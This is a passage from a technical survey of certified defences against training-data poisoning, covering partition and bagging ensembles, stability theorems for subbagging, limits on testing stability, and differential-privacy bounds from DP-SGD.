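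Nobody can train a model on every possible subsample, so Jia and colleagues train 1,000 models and use the Clopper-Pearson method to bound the share of votes each label would get across all subsamples. The same models vote on all 10,000 test images, and the method divides the permitted error probability of 0.001 among those images, so even a unanimous vote gives a lower bound of only about 98%.

On MNIST, with 100 images per model, the method certified 91.1% of test images against 100 arbitrary changes to the training set. On the digits 1 and 7, with 50 images per model, it certified 96.95% against 50 changes, while adding noise to every pixel and label certified no images against 50 changes. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy rose considerably when the models started from features that a network had learned on ImageNet, though the certificate then assumes that nobody poisoned that network.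 *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* later showed that the bagging certificate is a special case of a method that can also add noise to the subsampled examples.

### Deep Partition Aggregation

Levine and Feizi's Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA) does not use sampling. It uses a hash function to assign each training example to one of $N$ parts. For images, the hash function sums the pixel values and takes the remainder after division by $N$. One model trains on each part, and the $N$ models vote.

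Each example's assignment to a part must depend only on that example. If a developer instead assigned examples to parts in rotation, adding one at the front would shift every later example into a different part and could change every model. Training must also be deterministic, so Levine and Feizi sort the examples in each part and fix the random seed. Adding or removing one example then changes only one part and at most one vote.

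Let $v_A$ be the number of votes for the leader and $v_B$ the number for a rival. A changed vote can take one from the leader and give one to the rival, which narrows the gap by two. The rival therefore can't win after $r$ additions or removals if

$$r \le \left\lfloor \frac{v_A - v_B - t}{2} \right\rfloor,$$

where $t$ is 1 if a tie would go to the rival and 0 if it would go to the leader. The certified radius is the smallest value of this expression over all rivals. If 30 of 50 models vote "dog" and 12 vote "cat", the gap is 18, and the label survives 9 changes if ties go to "dog" and 8 if they go to "cat". The certificate holds with certainty, because the vote is an exact count.

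Replacing an example counts as two changes, because the hash may assign the new version to a different part of the data than the old one, which can change two models' votes. A radius of 9 therefore covers only 4 replacements. If each record had an identifier that the attacker couldn't alter, hashing the identifier would limit a replacement's effect to one model.

Adding or removing an example can change a class's vote share by at most $1/N$, and replacing one can change it by at most $2/N$. With $N = 100$, each CIFAR-10 model sees about 500 images and the limit for adding or removing an example is 1%, almost exactly the bagging figure for subsamples of the same size. Levine and Feizi made a similar comparison for 60,000 examples with 50 labels per model. In the worst case, changing 200 labels affects 16.7% of the models with fixed parts and 15.4% with random ones. Fixed parts are therefore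 only slightly worse in this comparison, and they avoid the sampling error of a random vote.

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) reports that DPA also does better in practice. On CIFAR-10, DPA certifies more than 46% of test images against 10 changes and about 34% against 20, while the bagging methods stay below 40% and 25%. However, the bagging figures allow each change to be a replacement, which DPA counts as two changes. Against 10 replacements, DPA therefore certifies about 34% and bagging somewhere below 40%, which doesn't show that either is better.

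The certificate extends to backdoor attacks provided that the attacker's pattern in the test input cannot fool models trained on clean data, as *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) removes this condition by combining DPA with Gaussian noise on the test input.

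### The accuracy lost to small parts

Each model is trained on only $1/N$ of the data, which greatly reduces accuracy on CIFAR-10. The table gives Levine and Feizi's results. The median radius is the number of additions or removals at which certified accuracy falls to 50%.

| Dataset | Models | Images per model | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Median radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
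| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |

Voting recovers part of the lost accuracy, since models that err on different images can still be right as a group. But ordinary networks trained on all of CIFAR-10 reach well over 90% accuracy, so even the best setting here is more than 20 percentage points less accurate.

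Using more parts raises the largest possible radius, which is about $N/2$, but it also makes the models less accurate and the votes more divided. On CIFAR-10, going from 50 to 250 models lowers the median radius from 9 to 5. The larger ensemble still certifies more test images against large attacks, 34.0% compared with 19.4% at 20 changes, because some images are easy enough for weak models to agree on.

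DPA can guarantee that no single training example would change the answer for nearly every test image it labels correctly. Wang and colleagues retested it with 50 models on CIFAR-10 and found that 70.15% of test images received the correct label and 67.85% were guaranteed to keep it whichever example an attacker added or removed. On MNIST with 1,200 models, the figures were 95.75% and 95.71%. The main drawback is that splitting the data among models lowers accuracy even without an attack.

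Those figures are for an attacker who can choose a different example for each test image. An attacker who must choose one example for the whole test set does less damage, since no single example can overturn every vulnerable prediction. Wang and colleagues calculated that accuracy with 50 models on CIFAR-10 would not fall below 68.79%. *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) computes the largest number of predictions that one attack can change at once. It also replaces bagging's random draws with a hash, which limits how many models each example can affect.

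Much of the accuracy loss occurs because each model has to learn what images look like from a small part of the data. If the attacker can change only labels, the developer can trust the images and learn features from all of them. Levine and Feizi built a version of DPA for this case that assigns images to parts without looking at their labels, so a flipped label affects only one model. With 1,000 models on CIFAR-10, it was 89.0% accurate and had a median radius of 392 flips. The label-noise method of Rosenfeld and colleagues reached 175.

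In the most extreme case, they used only the digits 1 and 7 and gave each of 13,007 models a single label. The method first sorts the unlabelled images into two clusters. Each label then counts as one vote on which cluster contains the 1s, and a test image gets the label of the nearer cluster. Accuracy was 95.5%, and every correct prediction would stay the same even if 5,952 labels, or 45.8% of the total, were flipped. No method can tolerate half the labels being wrong in a task like this, so the certificate is close to the best possible. This result depends on the two digits being distinct enough to separate without labels.

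### Overlapping parts and second-round votes

The DPA formula assumes that an attacker always changes a vote for the leader into a vote for the runner-up. Wang and colleagues' method, finite aggregation, checks whether the attacker could do this. It divides the data into $Nd$ pieces and trains $Nd$ models, each on $d$ pieces, with every piece going to $d$ models. Each model still trains on about $n/N$ examples, and one example still reaches $1/N$ of the models.

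The benefit comes from knowing which models share a piece. Suppose $d = 16$, and the 16 models that use a certain piece cast 10 votes for "dog", 4 for "cat" and 2 for other classes. Poisoning the piece can turn all 16 votes into "cat". This narrows the gap between "dog" and "cat" by two for each former "dog" vote, by one for each vote for another class and by nothing for the existing "cat" votes, for a total of 22. Under the DPA rule, the total would be 32. The certificate computes this number for every piece and adds the largest $r$ of them to find the most that $r$ changes can narrow the gap.

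*Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) uses information that the other methods discard from models that vote for losing classes. A network gives every class a score, so a model that votes "horse" still ranks "dog" against "cat". In the first round, each model votes for its top class. In the second, every model chooses between the two leading classes. Suppose 50 models cast 20 votes for "dog", 14 for "cat" and 16 for other classes, and 12 of those 16 prefer "dog" to "cat". "Dog" then wins the second round 32 to 18. The attacker must change 7 votes to tie the two classes, compared with 3 under a simple vote.

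The attacker also has new options, such as helping two other classes overtake "dog" in the first round, which eliminates it, or getting a stronger opponent into the second round. Rezaei and colleagues bound the number of changes each route requires, and the certificate follows from the smallest of these bounds. They apply the run-off to DPA, to finite aggregation and to a "boosted" DPA that trains $d$ networks on each part with different random seeds and averages their scores.

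The table shows certified accuracy in per cent, with 50 parts for CIFAR-10, 1,200 for MNIST and $d = 16$ where it applies.

| Method | Networks trained (CIFAR-10 / MNIST) | CIFAR-10, 10 changes | CIFAR-10, 20 changes | MNIST, 100 changes | MNIST, 400 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPA | 50 / 1,200 | 46.4 | 19.4 | 92.1 | 61.8 |
| Finite aggregation | 800 / 19,200 | 48.9 | 19.9 | 92.8 | 62.4 |
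| Finite aggregation with run-off | 800 / 19,200 | 51.2 | 22.1 | 92.8 | 65.3 |
| Boosted DPA with run-off | 800 / 19,200 | 52.7 | 27.5 | 92.7 | 69.7 |

Finite aggregation gains a few points at most and requires 16 times the training. The run-off is more efficient because it needs no extra networks. Added to plain DPA, it raised certified accuracy by up to 3.1 points on CIFAR-10 and 4.7 on MNIST. Against 15 or more changes on CIFAR-10, DPA with the run-off did better than finite aggregation that used 32 times as much training. The run-off can slightly lower accuracy on clean data because models that are wrong about an image also vote in the second round.

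Rezaei and colleagues' headline gain of 27 points over finite aggregation needs more caution. It comes from one CIFAR-10 setting with 32 networks per part, where certified accuracy at 20 changes is 47.6%. With 16 networks per part, that accuracy is 27.5%. On a traffic-sign dataset, going from 16 to 32 networks changed the results by less than half a point, so the additional networks are unlikely to explain the whole increase on CIFAR-10.

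### Certificates that look inside each model

All these methods assume that one poisoned example is enough to control a model's vote. For label-flipping attacks, Mohgaonkar and colleagues instead calculate the smallest number of flipped labels that would make each model vote for each class. If a model needs seven flips, they count seven, whereas the DPA formula counts one. Finding the fewest flips that change the outcome of the vote is then a version of the knapsack problem, which a computer can solve quickly at this size.

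On CIFAR-10, 10 models certified with this method withstood up to 26.5% more label flips, in the median, than 1,000 models did. Mohgaonkar and colleagues conclude that strong certificates don't require splitting the data into hundreds of parts. However, they have to use looser bounds for networks of ordinary width. The method also covers only changed labels, not examples with arbitrary contents.

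In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) ask the narrower question of how many changes an attacker needs to produce one particular wrong answer. If 50 models cast 30 votes for "dog", 12 for "cat", none for "wolf" and the rest scattered among other answers, "cat" can tie with "dog" after 9 changes, but "wolf" needs 15. A developer who fears one specific error can therefore claim a larger radius against it. Ghitu and Wicker developed the method for generated text, where many differences in wording are harmless.

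Partitioning also works for data that doesn't come as separate examples. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) applies it to graphs, which consist of nodes joined by edges. Each edge goes to one part, chosen by hashing the features of the two nodes it joins, so a poisoned edge can affect only one model.

### The lethal dose conjecture

Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, propose that no defence can tolerate far more poisoning than voting does. Suppose even the best learning method needs $m$ clean examples to classify a given test input reliably. They conjecture that, with a training set of $n$ examples, every defence fails on that input once the attacker can change about $n/m$ of them, up to a constant factor. The attacker knows the distribution of the clean data and may add and remove examples.

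Intuitively, if one example in $m$ is poisoned, a random group of $m$ examples contains one poisoned example on average, so a learner that needs $m$ examples cannot rely on getting a clean group.

Wang and colleagues prove matching limits for two extreme tasks. In the hardest task, the labels of different inputs are unrelated, so the learner can only memorize. If there are $m$ equally common inputs, it needs about $m$ examples before it is likely to have seen the input it is tested on. A dataset of $n$ examples contains about $n/m$ copies of that input, and the attacker only has to alter those. In the easiest task, the inputs fall into perfect clusters, one per class, and the learner only has to match labels to clusters. With $K$ classes this takes about $K$ examples, and changing about $1/K$ of the data defeats any defence.

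A more general argument considers two worlds in which the test input has different correct labels. Let $\Delta$ be the total variation distance between the distributions of a single training example in the two worlds. A learner needs at least on the order of $1/\Delta$ examples to tell the worlds apart. An attacker can make a dataset of $n$ examples from one world look exactly like a dataset from the other by changing $\Delta n$ examples on average. When $\Delta$ is smaller, the learner therefore needs more data, while the attacker needs fewer changes.

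If the conjecture is true, DPA with the most data-efficient learner is within a constant factor of the best possible defence. If DPA splits the data into $n/m$ parts of $m$ examples each, each model is reliable, so the leading class wins by a fixed fraction of the votes and the certified radius is proportional to $n/m$.

The general argument has a gap, however, because $1/\Delta$ is only a minimum and a learner may need far more examples. Suppose a training set holds 10,000 copies of one input, of which 55% carry the correct label and 45% a wrong one. A learner needs about 100 of them to identify the correct label 84% of the time, so $n/m$ is 100. A vote among 100 models splits about 84 to 16 and survives 34 changes. Counting all the labels gives 5,500 against 4,500, which survives 999 additions or removals. The ratio between these two numbers of changes keeps growing as the labels approach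 an even split, so no constant factor can bound it. The conjecture as stated therefore fails for noisy labels like these, and voting over parts is far from optimal there. The same gap remains in Wang and colleagues' third case, where the classes form overlapping Gaussian clouds, because they prove that a certain number of examples is necessary but not that it is enough.

Their experiments support the practical side of the conjecture. They trained the CIFAR-10 models with a richer set of random image alterations, such as changes of colour and angle, and each model needed half as many images to reach the same accuracy. The training data could therefore be split into twice as many parts, and the certified radii roughly doubled. On traffic signs, the models needed between a quarter and a third as many images, and the radii more than tripled.

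They also looked at a defence based on nearest neighbours, which had tolerated much more poisoning than DPA on CIFAR-10 when low accuracy was acceptable. When they used a nearest-neighbour rule with the same image features inside DPA, DPA's certificates became about as large as that defence's. The nearest-neighbour defence had done better because its learner needed less data. These results show that DPA improves as its learner does, but they don't rule out a better defence that nobody has tried.

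### The cost of training hundreds of models

Each DPA model trains on only a small part of the data, so 50 or even 1,000 models together process each example about as often as one ordinary model would. By Levine and Feizi's timings, training 50 CIFAR-10 models takes about 75 minutes on one graphics processor, and training 1,000 takes about 5 hours because every training run has some fixed overhead. Smoothing with pixel noise takes much more computation, since each of its models trains on the whole dataset.

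Methods that use overlapping parts lose this advantage. With 250 parts on CIFAR-10, Rezaei and colleagues measured training times of about 3 hours for DPA and 47.3 hours for finite aggregation with $d = 16$, which trains 4,000 networks. Bagging falls in between. With 1,000 models trained on 500 images each, one pass covers 500,000 images, ten times the size of the CIFAR-10 training set.

Voting requires storing every network and running all of them on every input, so the extra memory and computation are needed long after training. The MNIST results for finite aggregation require running 19,200 networks for each prediction. These networks are small, but the multiplier would be the same for large ones.

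A developer who worries about only one training example needs far fewer models. If five models vote unanimously, their prediction stays the same after any two additions or removals, and therefore after one arbitrary replacement. Each model would train on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images instead of 1,000, so the vote should lose much less accuracy. But one replacement could still change two of the five votes and move a vote share by 40 percentage points. Limiting that change to 1 point would take 200 models, each trained on 250 images.

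## How much one example can move an averaged prediction

Voting among models trained on small parts of the data limits the influence of every possible training example, but it gives each model little data to learn from. Soloff, Barber and Willett (2023) proved in *Bagging Provides Assumption-free Stability* that each part can contain half of the dataset or more if the guarantee only has to cover most of the examples.

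Their theorem applies to numerical outputs, such as a network's scores for each label, which usually lie between 0 and 1. An ensemble can average these scores instead of counting votes. The theorem also covers vote shares, because a vote is the special case in which every score is 0 or 1.

### Stability for every example or for most examples

Algorithmic stability means that removing one training example changes a learning algorithm's prediction only slightly. *Stability and Generalization* (Bousquet and Elisseeff, 2002) studies it because a stable algorithm's training error is a good guide to its error on new data. The paper measures the change in the loss, the penalty for a wrong prediction. An algorithm has uniform stability $\beta$ if removing any example from any dataset changes the loss at any test point by at most $\beta$. Hypothesis stability is weaker because it limits only the average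 change over random datasets and test points.

Soloff and colleagues use a definition between these two. The dataset and the test input can be anything, but a small share of the training examples may be exceptions. Let $\hat f(x)$ be the output after training on all $n$ examples and $\hat f^{\setminus i}(x)$ the output after training without example $i$. The algorithm is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-stable if, for every dataset of size $n$ and every $x$,

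$$\frac{1}{n}\,\#\left\{i : |\hat f(x)-\hat f^{\setminus i}(x)| > \varepsilon\right\} \le \delta.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the size of a movement and $\delta$ is a share of the training examples, so neither is a privacy parameter. Differential privacy is a stronger form of stability because it allows no exceptions and limits changes in the whole distribution of outputs.

### What averaging guarantees

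Subbagging is a form of bagging that draws each model's $k$ examples without replacement. Its output here is the average of the models' scores. Soloff and colleagues prove that the average over all possible subsets is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-stable whenever

$$\delta\varepsilon^2 \ \ge\ \frac{1}{4(n-1)}\cdot\frac{k}{n-k}.$$

The only condition on the learning algorithm is that its outputs lie between 0 and 1.

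For CIFAR-10, with $n = 50{,}000$ and subsets of half the data, the right-hand side is 0.000005. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the condition holds for $\delta = 0.002$, so at most 100 of the 50,000 images can move the average score by more than 0.05. The table compares this with other subset sizes. Its second column gives the share of subsets that contain a given image, and this share limits the effect of every image.

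| Images per model | Most that any image can move the score | Limit on the average movement over all images | Images that can move the score by more than 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.01 | 0.0002 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 0.10 | 0.0007 | at most 11 |
| 25,000 | 0.50 | 0.0022 | at most 100 |
| 47,500 | 0.95 | 0.0097 | at most 1,900 |

With half-size subsets, at most about $1/(4\varepsilon^2)$ examples can move the score by more than $\varepsilon$, whatever the size of the dataset. For $\varepsilon = 0.05$, that is at most about 100 examples, even in a collection of 50 million images.

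The guarantee weakens as the subsets approach the full dataset, but the predictions may not become less stable in practice. *Evaluating Ensemble Methods for Algorithmic Stability Under Data Perturbations* (Edelhertz, Nguyen and McCormick, 2026) found that one neural network was about as stable with subsets of 95% of the data as with 50%.

### Why few examples can matter at once

The proof begins by averaging over the subsets that omit example $i$, which gives the same result as removing $i$ from the dataset and subbagging the rest. Example $i$ can therefore matter only if models trained without it score $x$ differently, on average, from models in general, so the score must be correlated with the absence of $i$. The absences of different examples are almost independent, and a single score can't be strongly correlated with many nearly independent events. For example, if the score depends entirely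 on whether example 17 is present, the other examples have almost no influence.

To make this precise, suppose $K$ examples each move the average by more than $\varepsilon$. Their movements then add up to more than $K\varepsilon$. This sum equals $n/(n-k)$ times the covariance between a model's score and a count of how many of the $K$ examples its subset misses, with plus or minus signs chosen so that every movement counts as positive. A covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations. The score's standard deviation is at most one half, because the score lies between 0 and 1, and the count's variance is at most $K$ times $k(n-k)/(n(n-1))$. Therefore

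$$K\varepsilon \ \le\ \frac{n}{n-k}\cdot\frac12\cdot\sqrt{K\,\frac{k(n-k)}{n(n-1)}}.$$

The left side grows in proportion to $K$ and the right side only in proportion to $\sqrt K$, so $K$ can't be large. Squaring both sides and solving for $K/n$ gives the theorem.

Soloff and colleagues also show that the bound can't be improved much without further assumptions. They mark some of the examples and consider an algorithm that outputs 1 if its subset contains more than a proportional share of the marked examples, and 0 otherwise. With half-size subsets of CIFAR-10, about 63 marked images could each move the average by more than 0.05, compared with the theorem's limit of 100.

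Using a limited number of models adds sampling noise. The finite version of the theorem needs about 6,100 models, each trained on half of CIFAR-10, to guarantee that at most 0.4% of the images move the score by more than $\varepsilon = 0.10$. The number of models needed grows in proportion to $1/\varepsilon^2$ as $\varepsilon$ shrinks.

### An attacker can choose the exception

A guarantee that no image can move the score by more than 0.05 would limit each model to 2,500 CIFAR-10 images. Allowing up to 100 exceptions would raise that limit to 25,000. Allowing exceptions also makes the guarantee useful for ordinary bagging, where the limit for every image is 0.63 but at most 171 images could move the score by more than 0.05.

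Because the theorem allows exceptions, it doesn't protect against an attacker who chooses the example. Soloff and colleagues show this with a memorizing algorithm, which outputs 1 if the test input $x$ appears in its training subset and 0 otherwise. If $x$ appears once in the dataset, half of the half-size subsets contain it, so the average is 0.5. Removing that example lowers the average to 0. The theorem still holds because the other 49,999 examples don't affect this prediction, but an attacker would plant the one that does. A bound that covers every example therefore can't be smaller than the share of subsets containing a given example, unless we make assumptions about the learning algorithm.

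Real networks can come close to this behaviour. In the dog-and-fish attack, one planted image made a network with a retrained last layer misclassify the target. If the image did the same to every model whose subset contained it, it would determine half of the votes.

The exceptions can also differ between test inputs. Under the memorizing algorithm, every training example has the largest possible influence on the prediction at its own input, so the theorem gives little assurance to someone who wants to know how their record affects predictions about them.

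It is more useful for accidental changes, such as a randomly missing record. *Algorithmic stability implies training-conditional coverage for distribution-free prediction methods* (2023) extends the result to the removal of several examples. For replacement, Soloff and colleagues double the bound on the average movement, but they assume that the new example comes from the same source as the others, which may not be true of an attacker's example.

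### Why a test can't replace the guarantee

Training thousands of models takes a lot of compute, so a developer might prefer to train one model on all the data and test experimentally whether the training algorithm is stable. Kim and Barber (2021) proved in *Black-box tests for algorithmic stability* that such a test needs far more data than training does.

Suppose a tester can run the algorithm on any datasets, real, resampled or invented, and examine the predictions, but can't read the code. The tester wants to certify that removing one example from a random dataset of size $n$ moves the prediction at a random test input by more than $\varepsilon$ with probability at most $\delta$. This property is weaker than the one subbagging guarantees, because it concerns typical datasets and test inputs rather than all of them. The test must also be valid for every algorithm and data distribution,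 meaning it certifies an unstable algorithm with probability at most $\alpha$.

One valid test splits the data into separate datasets of size $n$. The tester trains on each one with and without one example, then compares the two predictions at a new input. If $\delta = 0.1$, an unstable algorithm would pass all 29 comparisons with probability below $0.9^{29}$, or about 4.7%. Passing all 29 therefore certifies stability at $\alpha = 0.05$, but the test uses 29 times as much data as one training run.

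Kim and Barber show that more elaborate tests can't avoid this cost. Suppose the tester has $N$ labelled examples and enough test inputs, and the algorithm's true probability of a large movement is $\delta^*$. The chance of certifying a stable algorithm is then at most

$$\alpha\left(\frac{1-\delta^*}{1-\delta}\right)^{N/n}.$$

When $\alpha = 0.05$, $\delta = 0.1$ and there is only enough data for one training run, even a perfectly stable algorithm has at most a 5.6% chance of passing the test. An unstable one may have a 5% chance, so the test barely distinguishes between them. Reliably certifying $\delta = 0.002$, the figure in the CIFAR-10 example, would take about 1,500 datasets of 50,000 images.

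The proof alters a stable algorithm so that its output changes completely if the training data contains one special value, and stays the same otherwise. It also changes the data distribution slightly, so that the special value appears just often enough to make the altered algorithm unstable. A tester with little data will probably never see the value, and without it can't tell the two algorithms apart. Any test that rarely certifies the altered algorithm must therefore rarely certify the original.

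This argument assumes that the examples are independent draws from one distribution and that their order doesn't affect the algorithm's output. It also assumes that features or labels can take uncountably many values, such as any real number, because otherwise the tester could try every value. Knowing that the algorithm always produces a simple model, such as a linear one, hardly helps, because the trap is in the training procedure.

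There are only finitely many possible digital images, so the original proof doesn't fully cover them. Luo and Barber (2024), in *Is Algorithmic Stability Testable?*, extended the limit to data of any kind and to testers with a fixed amount of computation, measured as the total number of examples used across all training runs. They conclude that, when data are limited, exhaustive search is essentially the only check that is valid for every algorithm. A tester could easily try all ten CIFAR-10 labels but not every possible image, because the number of possible images has 7,399 digits. Their limit doesn't rule out a better test when there are few labels and a large supply of unlabelled images, but nobody has shown that one exists.

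A developer can still analyse some algorithms mathematically. For example, nearest-neighbour methods and ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large weights) are known to be stable. The developer can also take one dataset and test input, retrain without each example in turn, and count how many removals change the prediction by a large amount. But the count applies only to that dataset and input, and it doesn't show how much a newly planted example could change the prediction.

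### Why a stable score can give an unstable label

Suppose the average scores are 0.501 for "dog" and 0.499 for "cat". Lowering the "dog" score by 0.002 and raising the "cat" score by the same amount changes the label to "cat". This can happen however stable the scores are, because the top two scores can be arbitrarily close.

In *Building a stable classifier with the inflated argmax*, Soloff, Barber and Willett (2024) solve this by sometimes returning more than one label. For each label $j$, let $R_j$ be the set of score lists in which $j$ scores at least $\varepsilon/\sqrt2$ higher than every other label. The inflated argmax returns every label $j$ for which the actual score list is at an $\ell_2$ distance of less than $\varepsilon$ from $R_j$. It therefore returns a single label when the highest score exceeds the next by at least $\varepsilon/\sqrt2$ (about $0.71\varepsilon$), and otherwise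 also returns labels with scores close to the highest. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, it returns both labels for scores of 0.51 and 0.49, but only the first for 0.52 and 0.48.

Two lists of scores less than $\varepsilon$ apart always produce answers with at least one label in common. In the two-label case, a switch from "dog" alone to "cat" alone requires the lead to go from $+0.71\varepsilon$ to $-0.71\varepsilon$, which means that the scores must move a distance of at least $\varepsilon$. Combining this rule with subbagging limits the share of training examples whose removal leaves no label in common with the original answer. For $L$ labels, the share is at most

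$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}\cdot\frac{1-1/L}{n-1}\cdot\frac{k}{n-k}.$$

Soloff and colleagues tested the combination on Fashion-MNIST, which has 60,000 small training images of clothing in ten classes. They set $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and trained 1,000 networks, each on half the images, so the formula allows at most 360 exceptions for each test image. For each of 10,000 test images, they measured how often the answer changed completely when they removed one of 500 randomly chosen training images. The last column gives the result for the least stable test image.

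| Scores | Rule | Correct single label | Average number of labels | Removals that changed the answer completely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | Highest score | 87.9% | 1.000 | 100% |
| One network | Inflated argmax | 87.3% | 1.015 | 100% |
| Average of 1,000 | Highest score | 89.3% | 1.000 | 96.6% |
| Average of 1,000 | Inflated argmax | 88.6% | 1.018 | 0% |

The combination removed all the measured instability and was still slightly more accurate than one network. However, the theorem doesn't guarantee this result for 1,000 networks, because it describes the average over all subsets. The version for a finite number of models, which Edelhertz and colleagues restate, gives a useful bound here only above about 43,000 models. The inflated argmax also doesn't stop an attacker, because it tolerates only small changes in the scores, and one planted example can move a score by up to 0.5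 when each subset contains half the training data.

Edelhertz and colleagues found that averaging can make a stable algorithm less stable. They predicted causes of death from interviews with relatives, using 6,115 training records and 500 models per average. Averaging made unstable classifiers much more stable, but for an already stable decision tree, the share of single-record removals that changed the label rose from 0.2% to 1.3%. They attribute this increase to sampling noise. In a similar test with another stable classifier, the labels changed about as often when they redrew the subsets without removing any record. Using 2,500 models instead of 500 didn't help the least stable test case.

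The inflated argmax removed most of this added instability, but partly because the measure counted a change as perfectly stable if the two answers shared at least one label, as "dog" and "dog or cat" do. A stricter measure divides the number of shared labels by the number of distinct labels across both answers. Under that measure, a change from "dog" to "dog or cat" counts as half unstable, and the improvement was much smaller.

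## Adding noise during training

Differential privacy limits the influence of every training example and doesn't require splitting the data into small parts. Neural networks usually achieve it through DP-SGD, which limits how much each example can contribute to the weight updates and adds Gaussian noise to mask the remaining influence. The resulting limit on a vote share has the same formula as the one in Cohen and colleagues' theorem for altered images.

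Noise added to training images has to be large enough to hide any replacement image. DP-SGD avoids this problem because it limits each example's contribution to a fixed maximum length before adding noise. The noise then only has to hide a contribution of that length, however extreme the example is and whatever its label.

### Differential privacy as a test

Differential privacy compares the outcomes of training on two neighbouring datasets, $D$ and $D'$. Its parameter $\varepsilon$ limits the factor by which one example can multiply the probability of any outcome, and $\delta$ allows a small extra probability. The datasets are fixed, and the probabilities come only from the algorithm's random choices.

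*Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Dong, Roth and Su, 2019) starts from an equivalent description of privacy, in which an observer sees the trained model and has to guess whether the dataset was $D$ or $D'$. If the observer wrongly reports $D'$ with probability $a$ when the dataset was $D$, then the probability of reporting $D'$ when the dataset was $D'$ is at most $e^{\varepsilon}a+\delta$. With $\varepsilon = 1$, $\delta = 0$ and a false-alarm rate $a$ of 5%, the observer detects $D'$ at most 13.6% of the time.

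One pair of parameters describes only part of what the observer can do. Dong and colleagues therefore use the whole trade-off function, which gives the smallest achievable miss rate for every false-alarm rate. They call training $\mu$-Gaussian private if distinguishing $D$ from $D'$ is at least as hard as deciding, from a single draw, whether a bell curve with standard deviation 1 has mean 0 or mean $\mu$. At a false-alarm rate of $a$, the miss rate is then at least

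$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(1-a)-\mu\right).$$

In Gaussian differential privacy, neighbouring datasets differ by the replacement of one record. A value of $\mu = 0.5$ is considered reasonably private and $\mu = 1$ borderline. At $\mu = 3$ there is basically no privacy, because an observer trying to tell which of two neighbouring datasets was used can reduce both error rates to 7%. According to *Near-Optimal Private Tests for Simple and MLR Hypotheses* (2026), this version of differential privacy is becoming accepted as the state of the art.

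Each value of $\mu$ corresponds to a curve of $(\varepsilon,\delta)$ pairs:

$$\delta = \Phi(\mu/2 - s) - e^{\varepsilon}\,\Phi(-\mu/2 - s), \qquad s = \varepsilon/\mu.$$

For $\mu = 1$, the curve includes the pair $(1, 0.127)$ and, approximately, $(4.4, 0.00001)$. A developer could truthfully publish either pair for the same training procedure.

### One step of DP-SGD

Ordinary training repeatedly takes a small batch of examples, computes each one's gradient with respect to the weights, and moves the weights a little way against the average. DP-SGD changes this procedure in two places. In Dong and colleagues' version, one step works as follows:

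1. Draw a random batch of $m$ of the $n$ training examples.
2. Compute each example's gradient $v$ separately and clip it. If $v$ is longer than a chosen limit $C$, scale it down to length $C$.
3. Average the clipped gradients and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $2\sigma C/m$ to every coordinate.
4. Move the weights a short distance against this noisy average.

Replacing one example in the batch moves the average clipped gradient by at most $2C/m$, because the worst case swaps a gradient of length $C$ for one of the same length pointing the opposite way. This distance is $1/\sigma$ standard deviations of the noise, so the step is $1/\sigma$-Gaussian private if the observer knows that the example is in the batch.

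Without clipping, a poisoned example with a gradient a thousand times longer than the others could dominate the average. Clipping shortens that gradient to length $C$, so the example counts for no more than any other whose gradient was at least that long. The update in step 4 uses only the noisy average, the current weights and fixed settings, and processing a private result can't make it less private.

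### How the loss accumulates over many steps

An example can enter many batches, and an observer could combine evidence from all of them. For Gaussian private steps with parameters $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_T$, the whole sequence has

$$\mu = \sqrt{\mu_1^2+\dots+\mu_T^2}.$$

The total is the length of the vector of shifts, $\sqrt{\mu_1^2 + \dots + \mu_T^2}$, because the $T$ steps are equivalent to one draw of noise in $T$ dimensions whose centre the example shifts by $\mu_i$ in dimension $i$. For example, 100 steps at $\mu = 0.1$ give a total of 1, and quadrupling the number of steps doubles the total. The formula still holds when each step depends on the results of earlier ones, as it does in training.

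With this rule alone, DP-SGD's guarantee would be useless. Fifteen passes over the 60,000 images of MNIST in batches of 256 take about 3,516 steps. With $\sigma = 1$, each step could have $\mu = 1$, for a total $\mu$ of about 59.

Random batches solve this problem. Each image has only a 0.43% chance of entering a given batch, and the observer doesn't know which batches contain it. Dong and colleagues show that, over many steps with a small sampling rate, the total approaches

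$$\mu \approx \sqrt2\;\frac{m\sqrt T}{n}\sqrt{e^{1/\sigma^2}\,\Phi\left(\frac{3}{2\sigma}\right)+3\,\Phi\left(-\frac{1}{2\sigma}\right)-2}.$$

For the MNIST example, this gives 0.43 instead of 59. A long sequence of steps with random sampling has a nearly Gaussian trade-off function, even though a single step's isn't exactly Gaussian. The sum of many small random quantities approaches a bell curve in much the same way.

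This formula is only an approximation, but a certificate needs an upper limit on the loss. Dong and colleagues also derive a version with an explicit error term, and privacy software can calculate upper limits numerically.

### Cohen's formula with a different distance

Fix a test input $x$, and suppose that a model trained on $D$ labels it A with probability $p$. Consider an observer who reports $D'$ whenever the trained model gives some other label. The false-alarm rate is $1-p$. The observer misses $D'$ exactly when a model trained on $D'$ still answers A, so the miss rate is the vote share of A after the change. Putting $a = 1-p$ into the trade-off function shows that this share is at least

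$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\mu\right).$$

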